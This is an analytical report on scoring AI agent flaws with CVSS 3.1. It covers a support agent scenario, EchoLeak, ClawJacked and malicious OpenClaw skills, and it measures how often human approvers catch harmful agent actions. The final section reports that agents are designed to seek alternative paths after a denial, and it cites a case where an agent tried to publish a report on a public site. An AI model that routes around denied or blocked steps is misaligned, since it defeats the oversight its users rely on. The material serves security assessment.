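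Suppose the hidden line makes the support agent wrongly refuse a customer's return as outside the shop's policy. The attacker has not read or altered any record. Integrity is still the closest fit, because FIRST defines it as the trustworthiness and veracity of information, and the agent's answer is information. In configuration C, a false note in memory could make the agent refuse every return for weeks. That would still be a loss of Integrity and not of Availability, because the agent keeps running, as the web server does after an attacker deletes its files.

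Integrity reflects whether the answer is wrong but not how much the decision matters. A High rating requires either a total loss of integrity or a direct, serious consequence for the impacted component, and a customer who loses money is not part of any component. An analyst could reasonably choose Low for a wrong answer about a return and might struggle to justify a higher rating for one about a loan or a medical appointment.

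An unauthorized payment fits Integrity better, because the attacker has caused a change in the shop's accounts that nobody with authority approved. The match is imperfect, because the records may accurately show that the money left. But the protection against unauthorized changes failed, and FIRST's definition of High also mentions protection.

A $5 refund and a $50,000 refund can get the same Integrity value because CVSS doesn't account for monetary losses. A shop can partly correct for this with the Integrity Requirement, an environmental metric that records how important accurate data is on a given system. FIRST recommends setting it to High for devices that hold data on monetary transactions. But the setting describes the system, so it would be the same for both refunds.

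The impact metrics capture even less of the harm from physical actions. If an attacker gets a building-management agent to unlock a door or switch off the heating, the analyst can record a loss of Integrity, because the attacker changed the device's settings. If the device stops working, the analyst can also record a loss of Availability. The same values would apply whether the device was a desk lamp or an industrial oven, and whether or not anyone was hurt. Wunder and colleagues cite earlier critics who objected that CVSS does not account for consequences for human life, for example when analysts score flaws in medical devices.

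An attack that runs up model costs may not raise any of the three impact metrics. Companies commonly pay for a model by the amount of text it processes, so an attacker can cause a loss by sending the agent into a long loop of pointless steps. Availability is the metric that fits best, because FIRST includes attacks that consume network bandwidth, processor cycles or disk space. But even a Low rating requires slower performance or interruptions. If the model provider supplies more computing power, the agent keeps answering customers at normal speed and the company gets a larger bill.

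A spending cap changes the base score. Suppose the attack works like the parcel email in configuration B, with High Attack Complexity and no user interaction, and causes no other harm. In a shop whose agent stops when it reaches the cap, the attacker can shut the service off, so Availability is High and the score is 5.9. In a shop with no cap, all three impacts are None and the score is 0.0, even though that shop may lose far more money. If the product offers a cap as a normal setting, the vendor would have to publish 5.9 as its single score.

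## How the eight values become one score

The base equation assigns a fixed numeric weight to each metric value except Scope. It combines the weights of the impact metrics into a number called Impact and those of the exploitability metrics into a number called Exploitability. The base score is roughly the sum of these two numbers. Scope determines which version of the formulas applies.

### The equation and its weights

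In the formulas from FIRST's specification, each metric's abbreviation stands for its weight.

| Quantity | Scope Unchanged | Scope Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Impact sub-score (ISS) | 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A) | The same |
| Impact | 6.42 × ISS | 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)^15 |
| Exploitability | 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI | The same |
| Base score | Impact + Exploitability | 1.08 × (Impact + Exploitability) |

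If Impact is zero or less, the base score is 0. Otherwise, the result is capped at 10 and then rounded up to one decimal place.

| Metric | Weights |
|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR), Scope Unchanged | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 |
| Privileges Required (PR), Scope Changed | None 0.85, Low 0.68, High 0.5 |
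| User Interaction (UI) | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability (C, I, A) | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* has the same formulas, but secondary accounts are less reliable. Wixey's *Prioritizing patching* prints 42 and 52 where FIRST has 6.42 and 7.52, although its worked example uses the correct 6.42. A calculator built from the misprinted formulas would rate every flaw with any impact as Critical.

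### What each step does

The impact sub-score combines the three kinds of impact so that each further High impact adds less than the one before. One High impact gives 0.56, two give 0.81 and three give 0.91. The same kind of formula gives the chance that at least one of several emails works, though FIRST's weights are not probabilities.

With Scope Unchanged, Impact is the sub-score multiplied by 6.42, for a maximum of about 5.9. With Scope Changed, the multiplier is larger, but the formula also subtracts a term raised to the 15th power. That term is negligible for most flaws but lowers Impact by about 0.6 when all three impacts are High, which flattens the top of the scale. Subtracting 0.029 from the sub-score makes Impact slightly negative when there is no damage, and the first rule then sets the score to 0.

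Exploitability is a product, so each obstacle reduces it by a fixed proportion. High Attack Complexity cuts it by 43% and required user interaction by 27%. An obstacle therefore removes fewer points when the attacker already faces others. Exploitability's maximum is about 3.9, well below the maximum for Impact. A flaw can score at most 9.8 if Scope is Unchanged, so a 10.0 requires Scope to be Changed.

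A flaw with no recognized damage scores 0 however easy it is to exploit, but the smallest recognized damage can add several points. If the support agent could leak only trivial details, Confidentiality would be Low and the other two impacts would be None. With no user interaction and Scope Unchanged, the flaw would score 5.3 if Attack Complexity were Low and 3.7 if it were High. The payment card industry's limit of 4.0 lies between these scores.

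FIRST does not explain why the weights for Privileges Required depend on Scope. A likely reason is that privileges on one component matter less when the damage is to another. For example, the administrator of a virtual machine already controls it, so a flaw confined to that machine gives them little they didn't already have. A flaw that reaches the host gives them access to a system where they had no rights. The higher weight for changed Scope means that requiring privileges lowers the score less in such cases.

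The effect can be large. A flaw that an administrator can exploit over a network, with Low complexity, no user interaction, Scope Changed and three High impacts, scores 9.1. It would score 7.9 if the weight for High privileges stayed at 0.27. The support agent's score is unaffected because its attacker needs no privileges, and the weight for None is 0.85 whether Scope is Changed or Unchanged.

That 9.1 comes from rounding 9.001 up. Rounding up also turns a result of 3.91 into 4.0, which moves it from Low to Medium.

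Computers store many decimals inexactly, so two calculators could round the same vector up to different scores. In JavaScript, 0.1 + 0.2 often comes out as 0.30000000000000004, which a simple function would round up to 0.4. To prevent this, FIRST suggests multiplying the result by 100,000 and taking the nearest whole number before rounding up.

### Eight scores for the support agent

For the leaked home address, Attack Vector is Network, Privileges Required is None and Confidentiality is High. Integrity is Low if the analyst counts the attacker's control over part of the shop's reply, and Availability is None because the agent keeps running. Analysts could most reasonably dispute the other three metrics, which are Attack Complexity, User Interaction and Scope.

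For configuration B, with High complexity, no user interaction and Scope Unchanged, the calculation is as follows:

- ISS = 1 − (0.44 × 0.78 × 1) = 0.6568
- Impact = 6.42 × 0.6568 = 4.217
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 2.221
- Base score = 4.217 + 2.221 = 6.438, which rounds up to 6.5

Varying the three disputed metrics gives eight scores.

| Attack Complexity | User Interaction | Scope Unchanged | Scope Changed |
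|---|---|---|---|
| Low | None | 8.2 (High) | 9.3 (Critical) |
| Low | Required | 7.1 (High) | 8.2 (High) |
| High | None | 6.5 (Medium) | 7.5 (High) |
| High | Required | 5.9 (Medium) | 6.9 (Medium) |

The same email leaking the same address can therefore be rated Medium, High or Critical. If the attack works 5% of the time, the values that best fit FIRST's text give 6.5 for configuration B and 5.9 for configuration A, where a person approves each reply. Microsoft's choices for EchoLeak correspond to the 9.3. An analyst who also chose Local for Attack Vector, because the shop exports its mail to a folder, could score it as low as 5.3.

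Attack Complexity makes the biggest difference, between 1.2 and 1.8 points. If an attacker found a much more reliable wording for the attack, an analyst would have good reason to raise configuration B from 6.5 to 8.2, even though the product had not changed. This conflicts with FIRST's intention that the score stay constant over time.

A changed Scope adds 1.0 or 1.1 points in every row. Required user interaction takes off 1.1 points when Attack Complexity is Low but only 0.6 when it is High, because the weights multiply. A vendor's approval step therefore lowers the score less if the attack was already unreliable.

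### One score for four configurations

Publishing a single score creates the opposite problem by giving shops with very different exposure the same number. Under FIRST's configuration rule, that number comes from configuration D.

If the code tool lets an attacker read, change and shut down everything on the machine where the agent runs, all three impacts are High. With High attack complexity, no user interaction and Scope Unchanged, the score is 8.1.

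| Configuration | Score if assessed separately | Score in a single worst-case advisory |
|---|---|---|
| A: drafts replies for approval | 5.9 | 8.1 |
| B: sends replies itself | 6.5 | 8.1 |
| C: also keeps long-term memory | 6.5, or 7.4 if false notes make Integrity High | 8.1 |
| D: also issues refunds and runs code | 8.1 | 8.1 |

The shop in configuration A receives a High rating for a flaw that is Medium in its own setup. The shop in configuration D receives an accurate score, but the score doesn't show that it is worse off than the others. If the vendor later gave configuration D a tool for making bank transfers, the score would stay at 8.1 as long as Scope remained Unchanged, because all three impacts are already High.

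If the vendor shipped configuration A as the default and scored only that, it would publish 5.9, and the shop in configuration D would see a Medium rating for a flaw that lets strangers run code on its systems. Underrating the flaw is worse than overrating it because it may leave that shop exposed, while overrating it would give the shop in configuration A some unnecessary work. Either shop could correct the score with the environmental metrics if it knew how to use them.

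### How the CVSS group fitted the equation

Multiplying the number of possible values for each of the eight metrics gives 4 × 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 2,592 possible vectors. Of these, 96 have no impact and score 0. The other 2,496 score from 1.6 to 10.0, so many of them must share a score. Two agents with the same eight values get the same CVSS score, whatever else differs between them.

In practice, analysts mostly use a small share of the possible vectors. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, found that 66 vectors covered 90% of the 73,446 CVEs with version 3.1 scores in the NVD in January 2021. The most common vector, which scores 9.8, accounted for 9,979 CVEs. It describes a low-complexity network attack that requires no privileges or user interaction and has a High impact on confidentiality, integrity and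 availability.

The weights come from expert judgment. According to NIST (2022), there was no independent measure of severity to check the scores against. The CVSS Special Interest Group, the committee that maintains the standard for FIRST, therefore used its members' opinions as the target.

According to Mell and colleagues, the group's members took a set of real vulnerabilities in 2014 and 2015, wrote a vector for each and sorted them into five severity levels. They then set a target range of scores for each severity band, and a team of mathematicians from Deloitte & Touche looked for an equation that would place each vector in its range. Because there were five levels but only four bands above zero, the team could choose Low or Medium for the "MedLow" vectors and Medium or High for the "MedHigh" vectors.

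The group found no equation that met every target. Correcting one vector's score moved others further from their targets, so the group accepted scores up to 0.5 points outside the intended severity band. For example, FIRST says that a combination experts consider High may score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3. Six of the support agent's eight scores fall in that range.

FIRST has not published the data behind the equation, so outsiders cannot repeat the fitting. More of the record survives for version 2. *CVSS-SIG Version 2 History* (Reid, Mell and Scarfone, 2007) lists base equations for seven drafts, numbered from 2.0 to 2.7.

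### A test against expert opinion

Mell and colleagues tested whether the finished equation matched the opinions of the people who maintain it. A program showed twelve members of the CVSS group pairs of vectors drawn from the 66 common ones. For each pair, they rated the first vector as much less severe, less severe, equally severe, more severe or much more severe compared with the second. They were told to rely on their own judgment and ignore the existing scores. The task took 3.5 hours on average.

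On average, two experts disagreed about 22.5% of the pairs of vectors and ranked 14.4% of the pairs in opposite orders. One participant had entered every answer backwards. The researchers noticed because the results were so unlike everyone else's, and they reversed the answers after checking with the participant.

A voting procedure then merged the 12 rankings into one, with 16 levels of severity. The researchers looked for scores that fully matched this ranking while staying as close as possible to the real CVSS scores. The two sets of scores differed by 0.13 points on average and by 0.40 at most. Only one of the 66 vectors fell in the wrong band, with a score of 6.8 (Medium) when the ranking implied High.

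This is good evidence that the equation orders common vectors much as its maintainers would. It is weaker evidence for the exact numbers, because the researchers chose the comparison scores to be close to the CVSS ones. The participants also knew CVSS well, so they may have had the familiar scores in mind despite their instructions. Nobody has formally tested the other 2,430 vectors with an impact.

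The test also started from finished vectors, so it did not check whether an analyst had chosen the right one. For the support agent, the choice of vector can change the score by up to 3.4 points, and better weights would do little to narrow that range. The largest error Mell and colleagues found in the equation was less than one-eighth as large.

### The objection to the arithmetic

Jonathan Spring and four colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute made a more basic criticism in *Towards Improving CVSS* (2018), which is that the equation does arithmetic on ordered categories. Low attack complexity is worse for the defender than High, but the definitions don't specify by how much. FIRST assigns them values of 0.77 and 0.44, so the equation weights Low 1.75 times as heavily as High. Adding and multiplying the weights also sets how much a change in one metric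 counts relative to a change in another, even when they measure unrelated things, such as the difficulty of an attack and the loss of confidential data.

With Low complexity, the support agent's flaw scores 8.2 if it needs no user interaction and stays within one security boundary. It also scores 8.2 if it needs a user to act but crosses a boundary. In the equation, crossing a boundary therefore almost exactly offsets the need for a user, and FIRST gives no argument for why the two should balance.

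Spring and his colleagues objected that FIRST had given no evidence, theoretical or empirical, that the formula as a whole was sound. They were not questioning individual numbers, such as why a weight is 0.77 rather than 0.81 or why the exponent is 15 rather than 14. They also noted that different communities could reasonably weigh the metrics differently. A hospital might care more about availability than a law firm does, for example, but both get the same base score. According to TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*, researchers at the institute believed that CVSS might be doing more harm than good.

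Mell and colleagues answer this criticism. Their reply carries some weight as an inside view, since 12 of the 13 authors were members of the CVSS group, including Spring himself. They agree that "such math is invalid in most cases" and that the formula was created through an opaque process. But they argue that the arithmetic is acceptable if people use the scores only to rank vulnerabilities. On this view, the equation's inner workings don't matter as long as it puts vectors in the right order.

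This is a reasonable defense of using CVSS to decide what to fix first, as most security teams do. It also supports using a cutoff such as the payment card limit, because a cutoff only divides the ranking in two. It does not justify averaging scores across a company's systems or calling an 8.0 twice as severe as a 4.0, since both depend on the distances between scores. Adding a fixed number of points to a finished score for some extra danger has the same problem. Version 4.0 replaces the formula with a lookup table based on expert rankings.

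## What happened when AI flaws were scored with CVSS

Between 2024 and 2026, three research teams applied CVSS version 3.1 to long lists of attacks on AI systems. In all three studies, many different attacks received the same or nearly the same values. Another problem, seen in published scores for real agent flaws, is that two raters can give the same flaw quite different scores.

### Fifty-six attacks scored by three models

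Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, scored 56 attacks on language models that other researchers had already described. They picked eight attacks of each of seven types:

- white-box jailbreaks, which get a model to break its own rules and require access to its internals
- black-box jailbreaks, which do the same without that access
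- prompt injections
- evasion attacks, which change a text slightly so that a model misreads it
- model extraction, which recovers training data or hidden prompts
- model inference, which reveals whether a particular text was in the training data
- poisoning, which plants corrupted data or hidden triggers in a model

Most of these attacks target a model on its own, not an agent with tools.

GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity each rated every attack. The researchers averaged the three answers for each metric and reviewed the models' reasoning. They had first tried this method on nine conventional CVEs, where the combined values matched 66 of the 68 published ones. That result may overstate the method's accuracy, because the published values had been available for years and may have been in the models' training data.

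The researchers used Shannon entropy to measure how much each metric's values varied across attacks. If a share *p* of the attacks has a given value, that value contributes −*p* × log₂ *p*, and the entropy is the sum of these contributions. It is 0 when every attack has the same value and 1 when the attacks split evenly between two values. Of the eight poisoning attacks, seven had an Attack Vector of Network and one had Local, so the entropy for that metric was 0.54. It was 0.81 for Attack Complexity, 1.00 for Privileges Required, 0.95 for Scope, and 0 for User Interaction and all three impact metrics.

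Mansour Bahar and Wazan judged the metrics by their entropy within each type. Applying the same formula to all 56 published vectors at once gives a different picture. (For two attacks, the paper's main text and appendix disagree, and the table follows the appendix.)

| Metric | Highest possible entropy | Range within the seven types | All 56 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector | 2.00 | 0 to 0.54 | 0.13 |
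| Attack Complexity | 1.00 | 0.54 to 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Privileges Required | 1.58 | 0 to 1.00 | 0.59 |
| User Interaction | 1.00 | 0 to 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Scope | 1.00 | 0 to 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Confidentiality | 1.58 | 0 to 0.54 | 1.41 |
| Integrity | 1.58 | 0 to 1.56 | 1.18 |
| Availability | 1.58 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers concluded that CVSS and similar systems are inadequate for attacks on language models because the values vary too little. The last column weakens that conclusion, since confidentiality hardly varies within an attack type but varies almost as much as possible across the whole set. The types group attacks by what they do, so attacks of one type have similar impacts. For example, every extraction attack steals data and has a High confidentiality impact.

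Two metrics do stay almost constant. Attack Vector is Network for 55 of the 56 attacks, and Availability is None for all of them. Both results are reasonable because most people reach language models over a network, and none of the seven attack types is meant to shut down a service.

The final scores varied more than one would expect from the entropy figures. The eight prompt injections received six different scores, from 5.9 to 9.3. Conventional flaws also often share a vector. The most common vector covers nine of the 56 attacks (16%), and the most common vector in the NVD covered about 14% of CVEs with version 3.1 scores in January 2021.

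Some of the uniformity came from the models that did the rating. Across the 24 jailbreaks and prompt injections, Perplexity's vectors differ only in Attack Complexity, so each of its scores is either 5.9 or 7.5. Llama's vectors have the same Scope and impact values for all eight attacks of each type. The two models assigned opposite Scope values in all 24 cases.

Averaging hid these disagreements and sometimes produced a vector that no model had chosen. For one prompt injection, the three models' scores were 6.1, 7.5 and 10.0, with a mean of 7.9, but the combined vector scored 9.3.

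The human reviewers also influenced the ratings. When GPT-4o rated white-box jailbreaks as harming only confidentiality, the reviewers asked it a leading question about integrity, and it changed its answer. Some of the printed scores are also wrong. For five black-box jailbreaks, Llama assigned the same eight values as Microsoft did for EchoLeak. That vector scores 9.3, but the paper lists 8.2.

The researchers also rated the attacks with three other systems, and those ratings varied little too. One system, Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), sorts flaws by how urgently someone should act. Seven of the eight prompt injections had identical SSVC values, so CVSS made finer distinctions among those attacks.

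The study is weak evidence against CVSS. Low variation in scores is a fault only if the attacks differ in severity, and the researchers had no independent measure of severity. They make a stronger case for adding an attack's success rate to the score. Some jailbreaks fail on a single attempt but succeed over several, and the two values of Attack Complexity represent such attacks poorly.

### Fifty-two threats under two scoring systems

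In *LLM in the Middle* (2025), Moia, Sanz and colleagues reviewed 198 papers and listed 52 threats to systems built on language models. They scored each threat with CVSS 3.1 and with the OWASP Risk Rating. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Its Risk Rating, in which analysts rate each factor from 0 to 9, predates the system it built for agents. The team used eight factors for likelihood and four for technical impact, and left out business impact.

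| Severity | Threats under CVSS 3.1 | Threats under OWASP Risk Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 0 | 6 |
| High | 15 | 19 |
| Medium | 29 | 18 |
| Low | 8 | 9 |

The two systems gave the same label to 29 threats. OWASP's label was higher for 17 and lower for 6.

None of the six threats rated Critical under the OWASP method is Critical under CVSS. The team gave all six a Network attack vector, High complexity, no required privileges, required user interaction and a changed Scope. With those values, the CVSS score can be at most 8.3, below the Critical range, even if all three impacts are High. The OWASP method has no factor for user interaction, so requiring it does not lower a threat's rating.

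That does not make OWASP's labels more accurate. They come from a grid that combines a likelihood band with an impact band, so a threat can get a lower label than another even when its likelihood multiplied by its impact is higher. For example, a threat with a product of 33.1 is labeled Medium, while one with a product of 24.4 is labeled High.

In the review, nine threats, mostly jailbreaks, share a single CVSS vector with a score of 7.6. OWASP's finer scale barely separates them, since six of the nine have identical values for all 12 factors. One reason for the similar scores is that the team assumed a successful jailbreak lets the attacker make the model behave as they wish, whatever technique they use. If that assumption is right, similar scores are appropriate.

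Moia and colleagues acknowledge that the scores are their own interpretations and that others might score the threats differently. They imagined one scenario for each threat and assumed that the system was vulnerable to it. They published only one rating per threat under each scoring system, so readers cannot tell from their data how much analysts would disagree.

### A healthcare assistant and its looping agents

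Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, scored whole attacks instead of single techniques, expecting the scores to distinguish attacks better. They modeled a healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians, reads health records and coordinates other tools. The attacker has one of three goals: to interfere with medical procedures, leak health records or cut off access to them.

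For each goal, the researchers drew a tree of the steps an attacker could take and gave each step the exploitability values of a comparable CVE. When the attacker could choose between several routes, they counted the easiest, and when the attacker had to complete several steps in order, they counted the hardest. They assigned impact only at the end, rating one of the three impact metrics High for each goal and the other two None. They kept Scope Unchanged throughout.

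Of the 15 attack branches, 13 scored 7.5. The other two scored 5.9 and 6.5.

The researchers had particular trouble scoring agents caught in endless loops, floods of prompts that run up costs, and leaks between customers who share a model. Version 3.1 has no direct way to represent any of these, so they used the four exploitability metrics as proxies. For an endless loop between an agent and its tools, they used values from an existing CVE and got a score of 7.5. For prompt flooding, the closest CVE had no official version 3.1 score, so they worked out a vector with the help of version 4.0 and got 6.5. They write that using such proxies "compresses distinct LLM attack families into similar exploitability values".

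However, their method accounts for much of the clustering. It scores a group of routes by the easiest one, so a single easy route makes the whole group count as easy. Most branches therefore reached the maximum exploitability of about 3.9. One High impact adds 3.6, and the total rounds up to 7.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi partly acknowledge this, attributing the result to their focus on systems attackers can reach over a network and to choosing a single High impact per goal.

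The difficulty with costs would remain under a better method. The looping agent scored 7.5 because the researchers assumed the loop would cut off access to health records. If the agent had kept running and the only harm had been a huge bill for the hospital, it would have scored 0.0, like the support agent in a shop without a spending cap.

The scores varied more once the researchers added defenses. The prompt injection branch's score fell from 7.5 to 6.5 when they protected one of the attacker's ways in, and to 5.3 when they protected all of them. Prompt filtering alone lowered it to 5.9. Adding human approval after protecting every way in left the score at 5.3, because the attacker's way in was already as hard as getting past the approval step. The researchers chose how each defense would change the metrics, so these figures do not measure how well the defenses work in practice.

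### Two scores for EchoLeak

Ratings of flaws in real products are better evidence than ratings of general techniques, because the rater has a specific flaw to examine. The best-documented case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw that let an email make Microsoft 365 Copilot disclose information.

Microsoft's score of 9.3 and the NVD's score of 7.5 both appear to be current. Lutra Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows 9.3 in the CVE record after an update on February 26, 2026. Intruder's *CVE-2025-32711*, which includes a social media post from October 31, 2026, lists 7.5 as the primary score. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) contains both vectors and dates the record's latest update to November 3, 2026.

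The score a security team sees can depend on the database it uses. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, scores the flaw 9.3 and labels it Critical in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), while Intruder labels it High.

Microsoft and the NVD agree on six of the eight metrics. The table starts from the NVD's vector and changes the other two to Microsoft's values.

| Change | Score |
|---|---|
| NVD's vector | 7.5 |
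| Integrity from None to Low | 8.2 |
| Scope from Unchanged to Changed | 9.3 |

The exploitability values are identical, so the whole gap comes from how the two organizations judged the damage. The two changes together raise Impact from 3.60 to 4.72. The equation then multiplies the sum of Impact and Exploitability by 1.08 because Scope is Changed, which adds 0.69.

The NVD's values are somewhat easier to defend. The CVE description mentions only information disclosure, which supports an Integrity value of None. Microsoft may have counted the attacker's influence over Copilot's behavior as a small loss of integrity, as an analyst could for the support agent. FIRST's valid-path example favors a Scope value of Unchanged, because Copilot already had permission to read the user's data.

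Genevois Informatique's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that an SSVC assessment was also added to the record on June 11, 2025, the day the record was published. The assessment rates the technical impact as partial and the attack as automatable, with no known exploitation at the time.

Microsoft's full vector also includes three temporal values: unproven exploit code (0.91), an official fix (0.95) and a confirmed report (1.00). FIRST's formula multiplies the base score by these numbers and rounds the result up to 8.1, which lowers Microsoft's own rating from Critical to High.

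The gap probably had little practical effect here, because Microsoft fixed the flaw in Copilot on its own servers and customers had no patch to schedule. If customers had needed to patch the product themselves, the gap could have affected when a team that handles Critical flaws first patched this one.

### Other Copilot flaws and OpenClaw

Two other information leaks in Copilot have inconsistent public entries. For CVE-2025-53787, STAR Labs' *Microsoft 365 Copilot's Business Chat* (2025) gives a vector string that rates Integrity as None and scores 7.5. The list of metrics below it rates Integrity as Low, which would raise the score to 8.2. The temporal score of 7.1 matches a base score of 8.2, not 7.5.

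The entry for CVE-2025-53774 has the same vector string, but the list of metrics from STAR Labs rates both Confidentiality and Integrity as Low. Those values give a score of 6.5, which also fits the temporal score of 5.7. This flaw is therefore High by the vector string and Medium by the list, while the first flaw is High by both. Microsoft rates both flaws Critical on its own severity scale.

These mismatches may just be errors in copying or updating the entries. They still matter to outsiders, who have little other information when the vendor does not describe the flaw.

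OpenClaw is an open source agent that runs on a person's own computer, where it can browse the web, manage files and run code. Many of its flaws have no CVE record. *What OpenClaw reveals about agentic AI security risks* (Ristig and Hill, 2026) reports over 255 security advisories for OpenClaw on GitHub, with disclosures arriving faster than the CVE process could assign IDs. Many security tools rely on those IDs, so even a severe flaw without one may not appear in a company's scans.

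Ristig and Hill don't give vectors for individual OpenClaw flaws, but they describe one, ClawJacked, that let a malicious website take control of an OpenClaw agent running on a visitor's computer and extract data. OpenClaw's developers released a fix on February 26, 2026.

An analyst could reasonably score ClawJacked with a Network attack vector, no required privileges, and required user interaction, because someone has to visit the website. All three impacts could be High, because the agent can manage files and run code. The remaining two metrics are open to dispute:

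| Attack Complexity | Scope Unchanged | Scope Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.8 | 9.6 |
| High | 7.5 | 8.3 |

Attack Complexity is debatable because the website had to break in by brute-force guessing. FIRST lists having to learn a target-specific secret as a reason to choose High, but a script can make the guesses with little effort. For Scope, Unchanged fits the Shellshock precedent if the damage stays on the visitor's computer, but Changed is easier to defend if the attacker uses the agent to reach other systems.

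In Ristig and Hill's description of ClawJacked, the website gained access through a conventional weakness and the agent's powers determined how much harm followed, although they present the case as prompt injection. The same two metrics would be in dispute for any program with those powers and a guessable login, with or without a language model.

Ristig and Hill also describe a danger to which CVSS does not apply. Attackers uploaded over 1,100 malicious add-ons, known as skills, to OpenClaw's community site. A malicious skill works as its author intended, so it contains no flaw to score.

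### Disagreement over conventional flaws

Analysts also disagree about flaws unrelated to AI. Wunder and colleagues found a 60 to 40 split on Scope for conventional flaws, so two of their participants chosen at random would disagree 48% of the time. The flaws included very common types, such as the top three from a 2022 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses.

People also disagreed with their own earlier ratings. *Consistency of CVSS*, a page from FAU, the German university where some of the researchers work, reports that 59 participants rated the same flaws again nine months later. Wunder and colleagues found that 68% of them gave different severity ratings the second time. This figure counts people, not ratings, so the share of ratings that changed may have been much smaller.

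The disagreement over EchoLeak is therefore not unusual. Microsoft and the NVD differed on two metrics, and the NVD also changed two of Adobe's metric values for the conventional flaw discussed earlier. The survey team opened another survey in May 2024, announced in FAU's *Survey on consistency of CVSSv4* (2024), to check how consistently people use version 4.0.

Analysts may still disagree more when scoring flaws in agents than in conventional software, but the three studies of AI attacks are not enough to tell. None reports independent ratings of the same AI flaws by several human analysts or includes a matching set of conventional flaws for comparison.

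When participants misjudged the Scope of a cross-site scripting flaw, Wunder and colleagues could mark the answer wrong because FIRST's guide covers that case, and better training could reduce such errors. But FIRST's version 3.1 documents have no example of an agent that uses its owner's tools on a stranger's orders, so two well-trained analysts can choose different values for Scope in that case and both cite the guide.

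## How much the agent does without human approval

Autonomy is the degree to which an agent's actions take effect without a person approving them. Configurations A and B of the support agent differ only in autonomy, since a person approves each reply in A but not in B. Their base scores, 5.9 for A and 6.5 for B, differ only because of the User Interaction metric.

The difference in harm can be much larger. In configuration B, a reply containing another customer's address reaches the attacker at once, and more such replies can follow until someone notices, perhaps because a customer complains. An autonomous agent may also try another route when a step fails, so blocking one action does not always stop the task.

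### What an approver is worth

Suppose the attacker's emails make the agent write 20 replies a day, each containing a different customer's address. Without a reviewer, the shop takes three days to notice, so 60 addresses leak in configuration B. Each further day of delay would add 20.

In configuration A, the number of leaked addresses depends on the share *c* of harmful drafts that the reviewer catches and on what happens after a catch. If the reviewer deletes each harmful draft and carries on, 60 × (1 − *c*) addresses leak on average. If the shop blocks the attack after the first catch, the average is (1 − *c*) + (1 − *c*)² + … + (1 − *c*)^60, because the tenth address, for example, leaks only if the reviewer has missed all of the first ten drafts. A reviewer who catches half the drafts lets through an average of 30 addresses in the first case and about one in the second.

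Two studies from 2026 suggest realistic values for *c*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers of its coding agent. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used the experiment to justify a product change. The testers may also have been less careful because they had no code of their own at stake.

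In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 proposed actions each, involving email, documents or purchasing. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt with a short description approved 55% of the unsafe actions. That fell to 32.5% for those who also saw the exact details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps, and to 24.2% for those whose interface linked the relevant steps to a statement of the action's consequence. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance. Half of the proposed actions were unsafe, a much higher share than in ordinary work, which probably kept the volunteers alert.

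The table applies these catch rates to the support agent.

| Share of harmful drafts caught | Addresses leaked if the reviewer only deletes drafts | Addresses leaked if the first catch ends the attack |
|---|---|---|
| None (configuration B) | 60 | 60 |
| 5% (Anthropic's testers after 50 or more prompts) | 57 | 18 |
| 13.6% (all of Anthropic's testers) | 52 | 6.4 |
| 45% (conventional prompt) | 33 | 1.2 |
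| 75.8% (linked consequences) | 15 | 0.3 |

An inattentive reviewer who raises the alarm can therefore prevent more harm than a careful one who just deletes bad drafts. But the figures in the last column hold only if each draft gives the reviewer a fresh chance to spot the problem. If the drafts look alike, a reviewer who doesn't know what to look for may miss all 60. An alarm also comes too late if the first action to get through is a large payment.

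Agents further weaken human approval when they work around a denied request or a failed action. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, reports that agents are designed to look for alternative paths after a user denies a request. Anthropic describes a case from its own staff's use of Claude in which an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. An automated check stopped it.

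Suppose an agent under an attacker's influence proposes the same harm in three different ways, and the approver judges each proposal independently. Even at the best catch rate in the table, the chance of stopping all three is 0.758³, or about 44%. A real approver might become more suspicious after the first attempt.

### Approval in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most prompts are probably for safe commands, so this rate alone does not show carelessness. But the same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, which suggests they read plans more closely than individual requests.

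Users also start a quarter of interactive sessions in a mode that bypasses approval prompts. An earlier study, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 previous sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the work. A user who monitors the agent can cut an attack short but cannot recall an email the agent has already sent.

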